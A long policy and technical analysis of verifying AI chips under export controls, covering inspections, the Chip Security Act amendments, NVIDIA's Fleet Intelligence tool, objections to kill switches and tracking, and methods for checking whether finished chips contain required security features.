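On-site inspection rates highly but is also the most intrusive method. The operator supplies its licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks, and inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment runs, because a 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers staged dummy servers for an inspection.

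Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips a company has now, but existing records show how many it has received over time. BIS required regular inventory reports from one group of approved foreign data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others. However, a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has since abolished the approval scheme, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

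Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them medium. They give a high rating to random return requests, in which an auditor asks the owner at short notice to send back a particular chip, so someone who has sold it can't comply. Nobody yet uses these requests for export controls. CSET considers "mail-in inspections", which appear to be similar, less robust than pings. The two studies otherwise arrive at much the same arrangement, with constant pings and in-person inspections when something seems wrong.

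This resembles the inspection half of Shavit's scheme, but the list of chips starts at the licence or customs filing rather than at the factory, so the list would omit chips bought inside the United States and smuggled out.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write such checks into law is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a much longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's annual defence bill.

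| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the rule | 180 days after enactment | One year, following a study due after 210 days |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
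| Who must supply data for a federal record of chips | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if, among other conditions, the rule would unduly burden US competitiveness |

Under the amendment, a mechanism need not involve the chip. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would qualify. So would a written "attestation" that all chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, so long as the company keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Pings through a trusted landmark are another option, and Commerce may accept other mechanisms that give it significant confidence. It may also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an American cloud provider could perhaps satisfy the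 rule in Germany with paperwork while a reseller in Malaysia had to run pings.

The amendment also drops some of the 2025 bill's more ambitious ideas. Cotton's bill directed Commerce to study ways to verify what chips compute and to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The June version lists neither as a subject for study.

The Chip Security Act's main obligation became looser during 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the requirement applied only to the extent that it was consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations.

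Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. The June text still uses "periodic", but it doesn't prevent Commerce from choosing random dates. Rehman similarly points out that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

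The argument over the bill came to include whether pings are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

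### Whether Commerce could still require more

Three of the amendment's six rules of construction bear directly on a factory mandate. Nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" impose requirements that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop the chip working outside a permitted area. Nor may the section be construed to direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply its requirements to a company that fabricates chips without designing them.

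Read literally, these clauses do not oblige the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but they do not forbid it either. Drafters who want to withhold a power more often write that a section does not "authorize" something. Other parts of the amendment fit the literal reading. Its definition of a security mechanism includes hardware, and at the later stage Commerce may require exported chips to "incorporate" enhanced mechanisms. The section also does not direct the Secretary to limit the department's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

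Those powers already extend to the factories. Holland & Knight explain that, under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the rule does not treat the designer as approved or authorised. The requirement depends on who designed the chip rather than what it contains, but it applies to the same companies that a factory mandate would bind.

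A chipmaker could fairly reply that Congress would hardly mention kill switches and foundries just to make them optional. The first-stage requirement also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted, which seems to exclude a circuit that no chip yet has. But the company might struggle to get a court to decide the point, because the amendment applies section 1762 of the 2018 Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules.

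The clauses probably leave a later Secretary some room to require hardware features, mainly at the second stage and from designers. They would be a poor basis for a rule that began with the foundry, because such a rule would contradict the text's evident purpose even if it complied with the wording.

A foundry that is exempt from installing a security mechanism could still have to report what it made. Commerce may keep a record of exported chips with the location and current user of each. To maintain it, the department may demand information from "any person involved in the design, manufacture, sale" and later handling of the chips. This reporting requirement comes close to the reporting half of an identity mandate, though only for exported chips. The section "Who would hold the keys and the records" discusses who should control such a record.

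Much of this depends on the final defence bill, which congressional leaders had not released by 4 December 2026. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act. Her unnamed sources said that the Act and two companion bills on chip exports had changed very little. She describes the Act as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. That wording fits the House amendment, which allows a choice of methods, better than the 2025 bill, which required a location check for every exported chip. It does not show whether the final text keeps the rules of construction or the manufacturers' duty to supply information. Congress also had yet to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

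### NVIDIA's requirement for foreign cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), NVIDIA describes the free tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance. The company will also continue to visit customers after delivery. The announcement came days before senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export compliance.

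Fleet Intelligence began as a monitoring product. A small program on the server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. That service can use NVIDIA's existing attestation service to confirm a GPU's integrity. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool covers the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes attestation only for the last two. An H100, a Hopper chip, would therefore report without attestation, although its hardware supports it.

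The software only observes GPUs. NVIDIA could not use it to switch off smuggled ones, even if it found them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA has not given a start date or explained how it will determine locations for audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays, which would make it a form of ping check, but NVIDIA's published description mentions neither landmarks nor distance. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply.

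NVIDIA says the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count. The requirement should raise that share, but the program runs on the operator's own server, so an operator who wants to avoid detection can refuse to install it or remove it later. Its main use against smuggling may therefore be to reveal gaps, if NVIDIA compares the GPUs that report with those it knows a customer received. Chips that passed through several resellers would be hardest to match.

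Having the seller run the check also creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid, because NVIDIA would be looking for evidence that its own sales had gone wrong. But NVIDIA has the keys, the sales records and a commercial relationship with the customer, none of which a new third party would have at the start. Customers may cooperate if the tool helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if doing so helped customers get approval.

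Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The new Commerce rule from November addresses this by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. Enforcing the rule means checking customers rather than hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud providers allocate to each customer, a method they rate medium and that nobody yet uses for export controls.

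### When rivals do not trust each other's chips

Export controls let one government set terms for companies that want to sell abroad. An agreement between rivals is harder, because each side would have to trust evidence from hardware that the other may have designed, made or altered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see this as a serious weakness of relying on features inside the chip. Their working paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It considers rules on using thousands of AI chips for several months, such as a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

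Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could check compliance largely independently of the others. One layer is security features in the chips, which could give the clearest view of what the chips did. But an untrusted supplier may have compromised these features, and some existing chips may be too insecure to use for verification, in which case states would have to replace them.

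Two other layers use devices outside the accelerator. Network taps, vetted by both governments, would intercept the data that chips exchange during a job and compare it with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues include Petrie and colleagues' proposed second processor in this group. The strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chip, but simpler taps could go into existing data centres.

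Analog sensors, such as power meters, would help inspectors check whether an operator has declared all its jobs. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs on a cluster that both sides trust, much as in Shavit's scheme. They would then compare the computing power those jobs needed with the data centre's total use, estimated from its electricity consumption. A large gap would suggest undeclared work.

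The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They rely on people and need the least new technology, so states could start them soonest. How well they work depends on how many employees know of a violation and how loyal they are, or how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on open problems, such as how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design (see "Whether a finished chip can be shown to contain the feature").

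Checking chips with outside devices weakens the argument for making a factory feature the sole basis of a treaty. A government that distrusts a rival's chips has little reason to trust a certificate from the rival's factory, and outside devices let it check the chips without relying on either. But someone has to make the taps, meters and trusted clusters too, and both sides have to be satisfied that they are sound. That should be easier for fewer, simpler devices designed for security from the start. The devices can also watch only the data centres where inspectors install them, so a treaty would still need a way to find undeclared chips, and counting chips at the factory is one of the few methods that could provide it.

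## The case against building in government-required features

Most published opposition to required chip features concerns the location checks in the Chip Security Act or a remote off-switch. The objections also apply to a factory mandate, because it would always put something into the chip, even if only a number, whereas the June version of the Act lets exporters comply through audits and paperwork. How strongly the objections apply depends on whether a chip has to carry an identifier, sign cryptographic challenges or refuse to run workloads.

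### NVIDIA's case against a remote off-switch

In August 2025 David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote in the company blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's normal protections, and a kill switch lets somebody disable the system remotely. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

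Reber mainly argues that secure systems rely on several separate safeguards, so that no single failure can bring everything down. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who gains control of it can shut down every chip that has it. Reber adds that the law normally requires companies to remove vulnerabilities. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked quickly to fix them. He also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages.

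Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that contain NVIDIA GPUs. Most proposals would not affect these. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which run AI outside data centres. But a hospital may also rent computing power from a data centre, so a shutdown there could still harm patients.

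Reber accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as "find my phone" on a phone. He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He does not mention serial numbers in his post, and NVIDIA sells attestation.

The line he draws between software and hardware is less clear in practice. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs start only with firmware that the company has signed, so the whole fleet already depends on keeping its signing key secret. A thief could use the key to sign firmware that stopped the chips, but would still have to install it on them. NVIDIA evidently thinks it can protect this key. A government off-switch would add another such secret, possibly one that more people could use, and give hostile states a stronger reason to try to steal it.

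NVIDIA has since moved partly away from purely optional software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software and would limit the types and quantities of chips it exports. NVIDIA also backs legislation that would give Commerce explicit legal authority for its rules on remote access to chips. Customers will know about the tracking software, but those who refuse it may have to buy elsewhere. The requirement is still consistent with NVIDIA's objection to kill switches, because the software can only observe.

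### Whether tracking is untested

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote that the association's members oppose smuggling but could not support "blanket mandates" for unproven on-chip mechanisms. He warned that rushing complex and costly security features into law could reduce trust in American chips. TechNet, another trade group, wants engineers to agree on technical standards before Congress passes a law. In the meantime, it wants more money and international cooperation for enforcement.

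Representative Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA contradicts the claim that tracking may be infeasible. According to Newsroom America, he recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a physicist who has designed chips, but he also supports the bill, and his word is the only evidence here of what NVIDIA said. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) draws on the same interview, so it does not corroborate his account.

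Other evidence supports Foster on the narrow question of feasibility. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. In TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (December 2025), an NVIDIA official describes estimating a GPU's location from communication delays with the company's servers. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Google uses something similar on its own AI chips.

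These examples mostly involve owners who want the system to work. Google runs its own data centres, and NVIDIA's existing Fleet Intelligence customers installed the tool for their own benefit. A smuggler would try to deceive the system. The industry's claim that tracking is infeasible is therefore weak, but it has a stronger case when it says that nobody has tested tracking at scale against hostile owners. The Action Fund replies that companies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. A staged rule could avoid this problem by starting with exports to a few high-risk destinations.

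Chipmakers also question whether the problem is big enough to justify a general requirement. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an NVIDIA spokesperson puts diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". It is unclear what this is a percentage of. Half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch's count would be about 100,000 chips, twice the number in Shavit's example of a month-long training run for a large model. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

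NVIDIA's account of the smuggling has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported. In December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). His later statement supports better checks of some kind, but it doesn't show that they should be built into the chips.

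### What a required function gives an attacker

Security engineers worry about any function that has more authority over a computer than its owner does. A licence check, for example, has to read a file from outside, verify its signature and be able to slow the chip down. It has to run where the owner can't override it, or a smuggler would switch it off. An attacker who finds an error in that code may gain the same authority. The owner may be unable to inspect or remove the code and has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

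In a critique of the 2025 bill, Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American companies would sell the same chips at home and to allies. An attacker who learned to exploit the location function on a chip in Asia could use the same method against a US military data centre. A flaw in the circuits might also remain as long as the chips were in use, even after newer models had corrected it. O'Grady also expects the added functions to use some power and processing time, although a location check that runs a few times a day should need very little of either.

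If each of a million chips had a 1 per cent chance of breaking in a given year, about 10,000 would break and their owners would replace them. If the chips never broke individually but shared an off-switch that an attacker had a 1 per cent chance of capturing in a year, the average loss would still be 10,000 chips a year. But owners would lose nothing in most years and could lose all million at once. Even a well-protected off-switch may therefore not be worth the risk if the computing it controls is important enough. The figures here are illustrative, and the real probability of capture is unknown.

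A chip with an offline licence would not need to accept shutdown commands over the internet, which would remove one danger. But an attacker who disabled the licensing office, or a government that stopped issuing licences, could cause the same shutdown a few weeks or months later.

Monitoring functions carry smaller risks, but they can still expose information to outsiders. Lava, an Israeli security firm, recently used an NVIDIA tool for monitoring server health to find 32 of the company's export-restricted B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. People outside a data centre's network can often reach the tool, which doesn't always require a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. The discovery was useful to anyone enforcing US export controls, but it also meant that a foreign company had read part of China Telecom's inventory through a maintenance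 program. O'Grady fears the same thing could happen to American agencies.

The Action Fund replies that ping-based location checks would not be a backdoor or a kill switch. It says the software would operate openly, stay under the control of the chip's owner, use the secure channels that already carry attestation, and be unable to see a customer's data or stop the chip. TRT World reports that unnamed security specialists believe companies can add location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' information.

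Letting owners control the verification software answers much of the security objection, but it makes the check less useful because a smuggler can turn it off. If the owner can't turn it off, the chip contains the kind of function Reber objects to. Supporters can accept that owners may disable the check if they treat a chip's failure to respond as a warning and send someone to inspect it, as CSET recommends. They would then need a reliable list of chips more than an unbreakable function in each one. They would still have to investigate customers, since, as O'Grady notes, a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

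### China's inquiry into the H20

China has already shown how a foreign government might react to suspected tracking. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

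The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that the technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked the first reason to Senator Cotton's bill. The regulator did not describe any backdoor found in an H20, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any (Fortune, 2025). China thus acted on a proposal in Congress and remarks about technical feasibility, more than a year before the Chip Security Act came close to passing.

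Trade politics may also have influenced the timing of the summons. Washington had restricted sales of the H20 in April, and NVIDIA had announced only weeks before the summons that it would resume them. When the United States decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200, TRT World reported that some analysts doubted Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

Sales did turn out to be small. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, and that none had shipped as of that month. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) says that Beijing has been slow to approve purchases of the H200. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the chip to China. Fear of tracking may be part of the explanation, but Beijing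 also wants to support Chinese chipmakers, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on each H200. The delay therefore can't show how much the security concern matters on its own.

Many Chinese buyers still want the chips. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of NVIDIA's listed Chinese partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. Some of the tenders specified NVIDIA chips. The records do not prove that anyone delivered them, and those from before July 2025 cannot show the effect of the summons. Eastland reports that NVIDIA still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The banned B300s in China Telecom's network are perhaps the clearest sign that a state company may use American hardware despite the regulator's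 concerns.

### Whether buyers would choose other chips

The trade groups expect other countries to react similarly. TechNet argues that foreign governments may believe remote checks let Washington see into computer systems in their countries, even if the checks reveal no customer data. Those governments might then require local control of their data centres or exclude American suppliers. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free".

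The Action Fund replies that companies would hold the location data and would tell the government only when they had credible evidence of smuggling. That is unlikely to reassure a foreign ministry, because American companies have to obey American law. The reply also fits poorly with the June version of the Act, which lets Commerce keep its own record of exported chips.

Neither trade group names a buyer that has rejected an AI chip because of tracking. Flynn cites countries that want to replace American software with open-source programs or have banned some American software from government use. He calls the worries behind these decisions unfounded, but his examples show that governments sometimes act on such worries. They are weak evidence about chips, though, because software is easier to replace than an advanced accelerator. O'Grady says only that countries "may begin" to choose other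 suppliers.

This lack of cases is weak evidence, because no government has yet required tracking in AI chips. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign cloud companies will be the first test. The only relevant reaction so far from a possible customer came from Rudometkin, who said his company would adopt the software if it made approval easier.

Buyers also lack a good alternative to American chips. FDD Action, a lobbying group that favours a tougher policy towards China, endorses the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). The endorsement cites the former US official Chris McGuire, who says that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expects the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. If he is right about the present gap, a company that switched to avoid tracking would need about five times as many chips for the same work, and would have to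 move its software. A government that fears a wartime shutdown might still switch for its most sensitive systems. The objection would become stronger if Huawei caught up.

The Action Fund argues that tracking could even increase sales, because officials could approve more customers. Without it, Washington may block exports to whole regions where smuggling is common and so push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The gain depends on Washington relaxing its controls for buyers who accept the checks, as CNAS proposed.

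A factory mandate would change the competition somewhat. NVIDIA's tracking rule affects only NVIDIA's customers, who could turn to AMD. A rule for TSMC would cover every designer that has chips made there, so none would gain an advantage by leaving the feature out. Buyers who wanted a chip without it would mostly have to look to Chinese factories. But foreign governments might start to suspect every advanced chip TSMC makes, including those from designers outside the United States.

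### How the objections apply to each level of mandate

The table sets the main objections against the three kinds of factory mandate described in the first section.

| Objection | Identity mandate | Attestation mandate | Use-limiting mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could exploit the feature | A fused number gives them little to attack, but they could steal the registry | A flaw could reveal information or allow false reports | A flaw or stolen signing key could slow or stop many chips |
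| The technology is untested | Weak: factories already record such numbers | Partly true: it works today, but not reliably against hostile owners | Strong: no prototype withstands a hostile owner |
| Foreign governments will object | Mainly to a registry under US control | To remote questions from a US company or agency | To both, and to the power to cut off computing |
| Buyers will go elsewhere | Little reason to | Possible, but no known case | Most likely, though no product yet exists to test it |

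An identity mandate could require less than NVIDIA already does. The effects of an attestation mandate would depend largely on who could request attestations from the chips. A customer gains protection by checking a rented GPU, but an owner who has to provide attestations to a foreign government gains nothing directly.

Opponents can still object to an identity mandate as the first step towards limits on use, and Foster's own plans give them some grounds. Before the 2025 bill, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act that Congress is now considering leaves out the start-up rule, but Newsroom America reports that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

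A rule that required only a number burned into fuses would be fairly safe from this objection, because the number can't later become an off-switch. But supporters who hope to add limits later want the first generation of chips to include the three features that firmware licensing needs. Those features have ordinary security uses, and they would also let a later government impose a licence without changing the hardware. Opponents of an off-switch have good reason to resist a rule written for that purpose.

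## Whether a finished chip can be shown to contain the feature

Supporters and opponents of a factory mandate both tend to assume that compliance can be checked. This is easy for a serial number stored in fuses, which a test machine can read. It is harder for a root of trust or a licence check, because a factory certifying one would be claiming that the approved design contains the feature, that the factory built the design unchanged, and that the feature works in the particular chip.

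Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A designer may connect a security block so badly that it protects nothing, and the foundry may reproduce the mistake exactly. A foundry employee may alter a sound design before it reaches the silicon. Test staff may skip the step that burns in the key, leaving a correctly built chip without an identity. Inspectors can check in several ways, some of which destroy the chip.

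| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Cost | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The design contains a working feature | Anything that changes later | Months of expert work and access to trade secrets | No chip exists yet |
| File comparison | The foundry received the approved layout | Changes made during mask-making or production | Low | No chip exists yet |
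| Live attestation test | The chip has a genuine key and recognised firmware | Hidden circuits and copied keys | Seconds per chip | Yes |
| Electrical fingerprinting | Large circuits are missing or have been added | Small changes, and flaws that the reference chip shares | Test equipment and proven reference chips | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Large blocks are in the right places | Individual transistors | Fairly low | Yes |
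| X-ray imaging | The parts of a package, or fine wiring at a few large facilities | Small details in ordinary scans | From routine to very high | Only in the coarser scans |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | Most logic circuits match the layout | Look-alike circuits and some changes to the silicon itself | A specialist laboratory and days of work | No |

### Checking the design and the file

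A design review starts with the designer's description of the circuits. Baker and colleagues suggest that reviewers use ordinary test cases, deliberate attempts to break the design, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Formal verification takes a lot of labour and is difficult to apply to complex hardware, so it is more practical for a small security block than for a whole accelerator.

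But reviewers would have to look beyond the security block. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the parts it should control. A designer could include Caliptra's published circuits exactly as written and still build an accelerator that operates independently of them. To rule this out, reviewers would need to see how the root of trust connects to the rest of the chip, and designers consider much of that secret. Baker and colleagues think a designer might accept disclosure because customers would trust the product more. They also cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. That is unlikely to reassure a designer who still has secrets to protect.

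*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers between them, tried to remove weaknesses that would let someone tamper with representative layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Three specialists then tried new ways of inserting hardware trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the specialists could exploit. The contest used only design files, so it measured how well designers can prevent tampering and did not test whether an inspector would find it in a finished chip.

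After the review, somebody has to confirm that the foundry received the approved layout. The designer and the foundry can each compute a hash of the file, and the hashes will differ if even one shape has changed. This check takes almost no effort and would reveal changes made by someone who intercepted the file or broke into the foundry's upload system. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, treat both as realistic attackers. They also consider a lone foundry employee with access to intermediate files, whose changes would pass through normal production without anyone else's help.

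A hash is less useful against that employee. Before making masks, the foundry adjusts the layout to compensate for the way light spreads around very small shapes, so the mask data legitimately differ from the approved file. Dorschel and colleagues recommend signed files, strict limits on access and a log of every change as the baseline for any other protection. A foundry could certify that it has all three in place. The logs would help it catch a dishonest employee, but the foundry could falsify them itself.

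### Testing the working chip

The cheapest check on a finished chip is a live attestation test, which uses the same challenge and signed report as a cloud customer's program. A factory could run it in seconds on every chip at final test. It would detect a missing key, a key without a valid certificate, unrecognised firmware or a debugging function left open.

Testing a limit on use takes more effort, because the tester has to trigger the limit. If an expired licence is supposed to slow a chip to 1 per cent of its speed, the tester has to load an expired licence and measure the speed. The tester should then try the obvious ways to bypass the limit, such as cutting the power or resetting the clock. A pass shows only that the limit works under the conditions tested.

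Functional tests can miss a hidden circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. If that signal is one specific 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers every second would need almost 600 years to get through all of the about 18 billion billion possibilities. Dorschel and colleagues therefore regard functional tests as routine and worthwhile, but only as a complement to physical inspection.

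Attestation also relies on the circuits that do the measuring. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware helps to measure itself when a chip starts, so malicious firmware might hide itself. They suggest that inspectors may need to open some chips and scan the memory that stores the firmware that runs first.

Electrical fingerprinting looks for hidden circuits indirectly, by running the same program on a suspect chip and a known good one and comparing their power use, running time or radio emissions. A chip uses more current if it has extra circuits and less if some are missing. But unaltered chips also differ slightly because of manufacturing variation, which is what makes physical unclonable functions possible, and a small change can't be distinguished from that variation.

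*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at a trojan between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. On the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, engineers would typically miss anything smaller than 8 million to 80 million transistors. The distributed security design that Ansari describes would use up to 400 million, so engineers might notice if a factory left it out completely, provided it would have been active during the measurement. But each of its 10,000 blocks has fewer than 40,000 transistors, about 200 times too few to detect even if the limit is 8 million.

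The method also needs a good chip to compare against. If a foundry has put the same flaw into every chip, the reference chip will have it too and the fingerprints will match. Engineers can measure several chips and then take them apart to confirm that they are sound, but the fingerprint is then only as reliable as that inspection. Designers can instead add circuits that detect tampering, but according to the 2015 paper, a factory able to insert a trojan could also alter those circuits.

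### Seeing inside without taking the chip apart

Silicon is nearly transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can look through the back of a die and see the outlines of its larger circuits. Inspectors could use fairly cheap equipment to check that a security block of the right size was in the right place, without harming the die. They could not check what the block did, because the wavelength of the light is around a micrometre, while transistors in the newest chips are only tens of nanometres apart. Stacking dies makes inspection harder. On AMD's MI355X, the compute dies cover the two dies that handle memory and communication, so a camera above the package would have little chance of seeing the lower ones.

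X-rays pass through the whole package. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes scans, at resolutions of 0.7 and 1.28 micrometres, of NVIDIA's Tesla P100, an older data-centre GPU packaged with TSMC's CoWoS technique. The sharper scan shows significantly more detail, but 0.7 micrometres is still more than ten times the spacing between modern transistors. The fine wiring between the dies is hard to make out, and dense solder bumps distort the image around them. Scans like these could probably confirm that a package contained the right number of dies and memory stacks, or that a separate security chip was present, but would not show whether that chip worked.

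Laboratory X-ray imaging of circuits is getting faster. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) that commercial X-ray tools usually resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Their group at NIST built its own tool inside an electron microscope and added a faster detector. The upgraded tool imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a circuit in just over 10 hours. The same region had previously taken about 240 hours, and they estimate that less than two hours would have given similar quality. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to show wires 160 nanometres wide.

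The circuit came from a 130-nanometre process, which is more than 20 years old. The volume is equivalent to a cube about 11 micrometres on a side. To let enough X-rays through, the researchers also thinned the sample to six layers of circuitry, about 3.3 micrometres thick, so this chip did not survive either.

The sharpest X-ray images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce extremely bright X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that a team at a Swiss synchrotron reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, improving on its 2017 record of 15 nanometres. The researchers moved the sample through the beam in tiny steps, recorded the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and reconstructed the image by computer. The sample came from a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process, and the image showed structures down to individual transistors.

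The researchers used an ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip. X-ray imaging may not damage the sample, but cutting it out destroyed the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

Inspecting a whole die this way would take far too long. A circular sample 5 micrometres across covers about 20 square micrometres, so inspectors would need about five million samples to cover one square centimetre. At 40 hours per sample, one instrument would take about 23,000 years. At one hour per sample, it would take about 570 years, not counting the time needed to cut the samples. Inspectors could realistically examine only a few chosen spots, such as parts of the root of trust.

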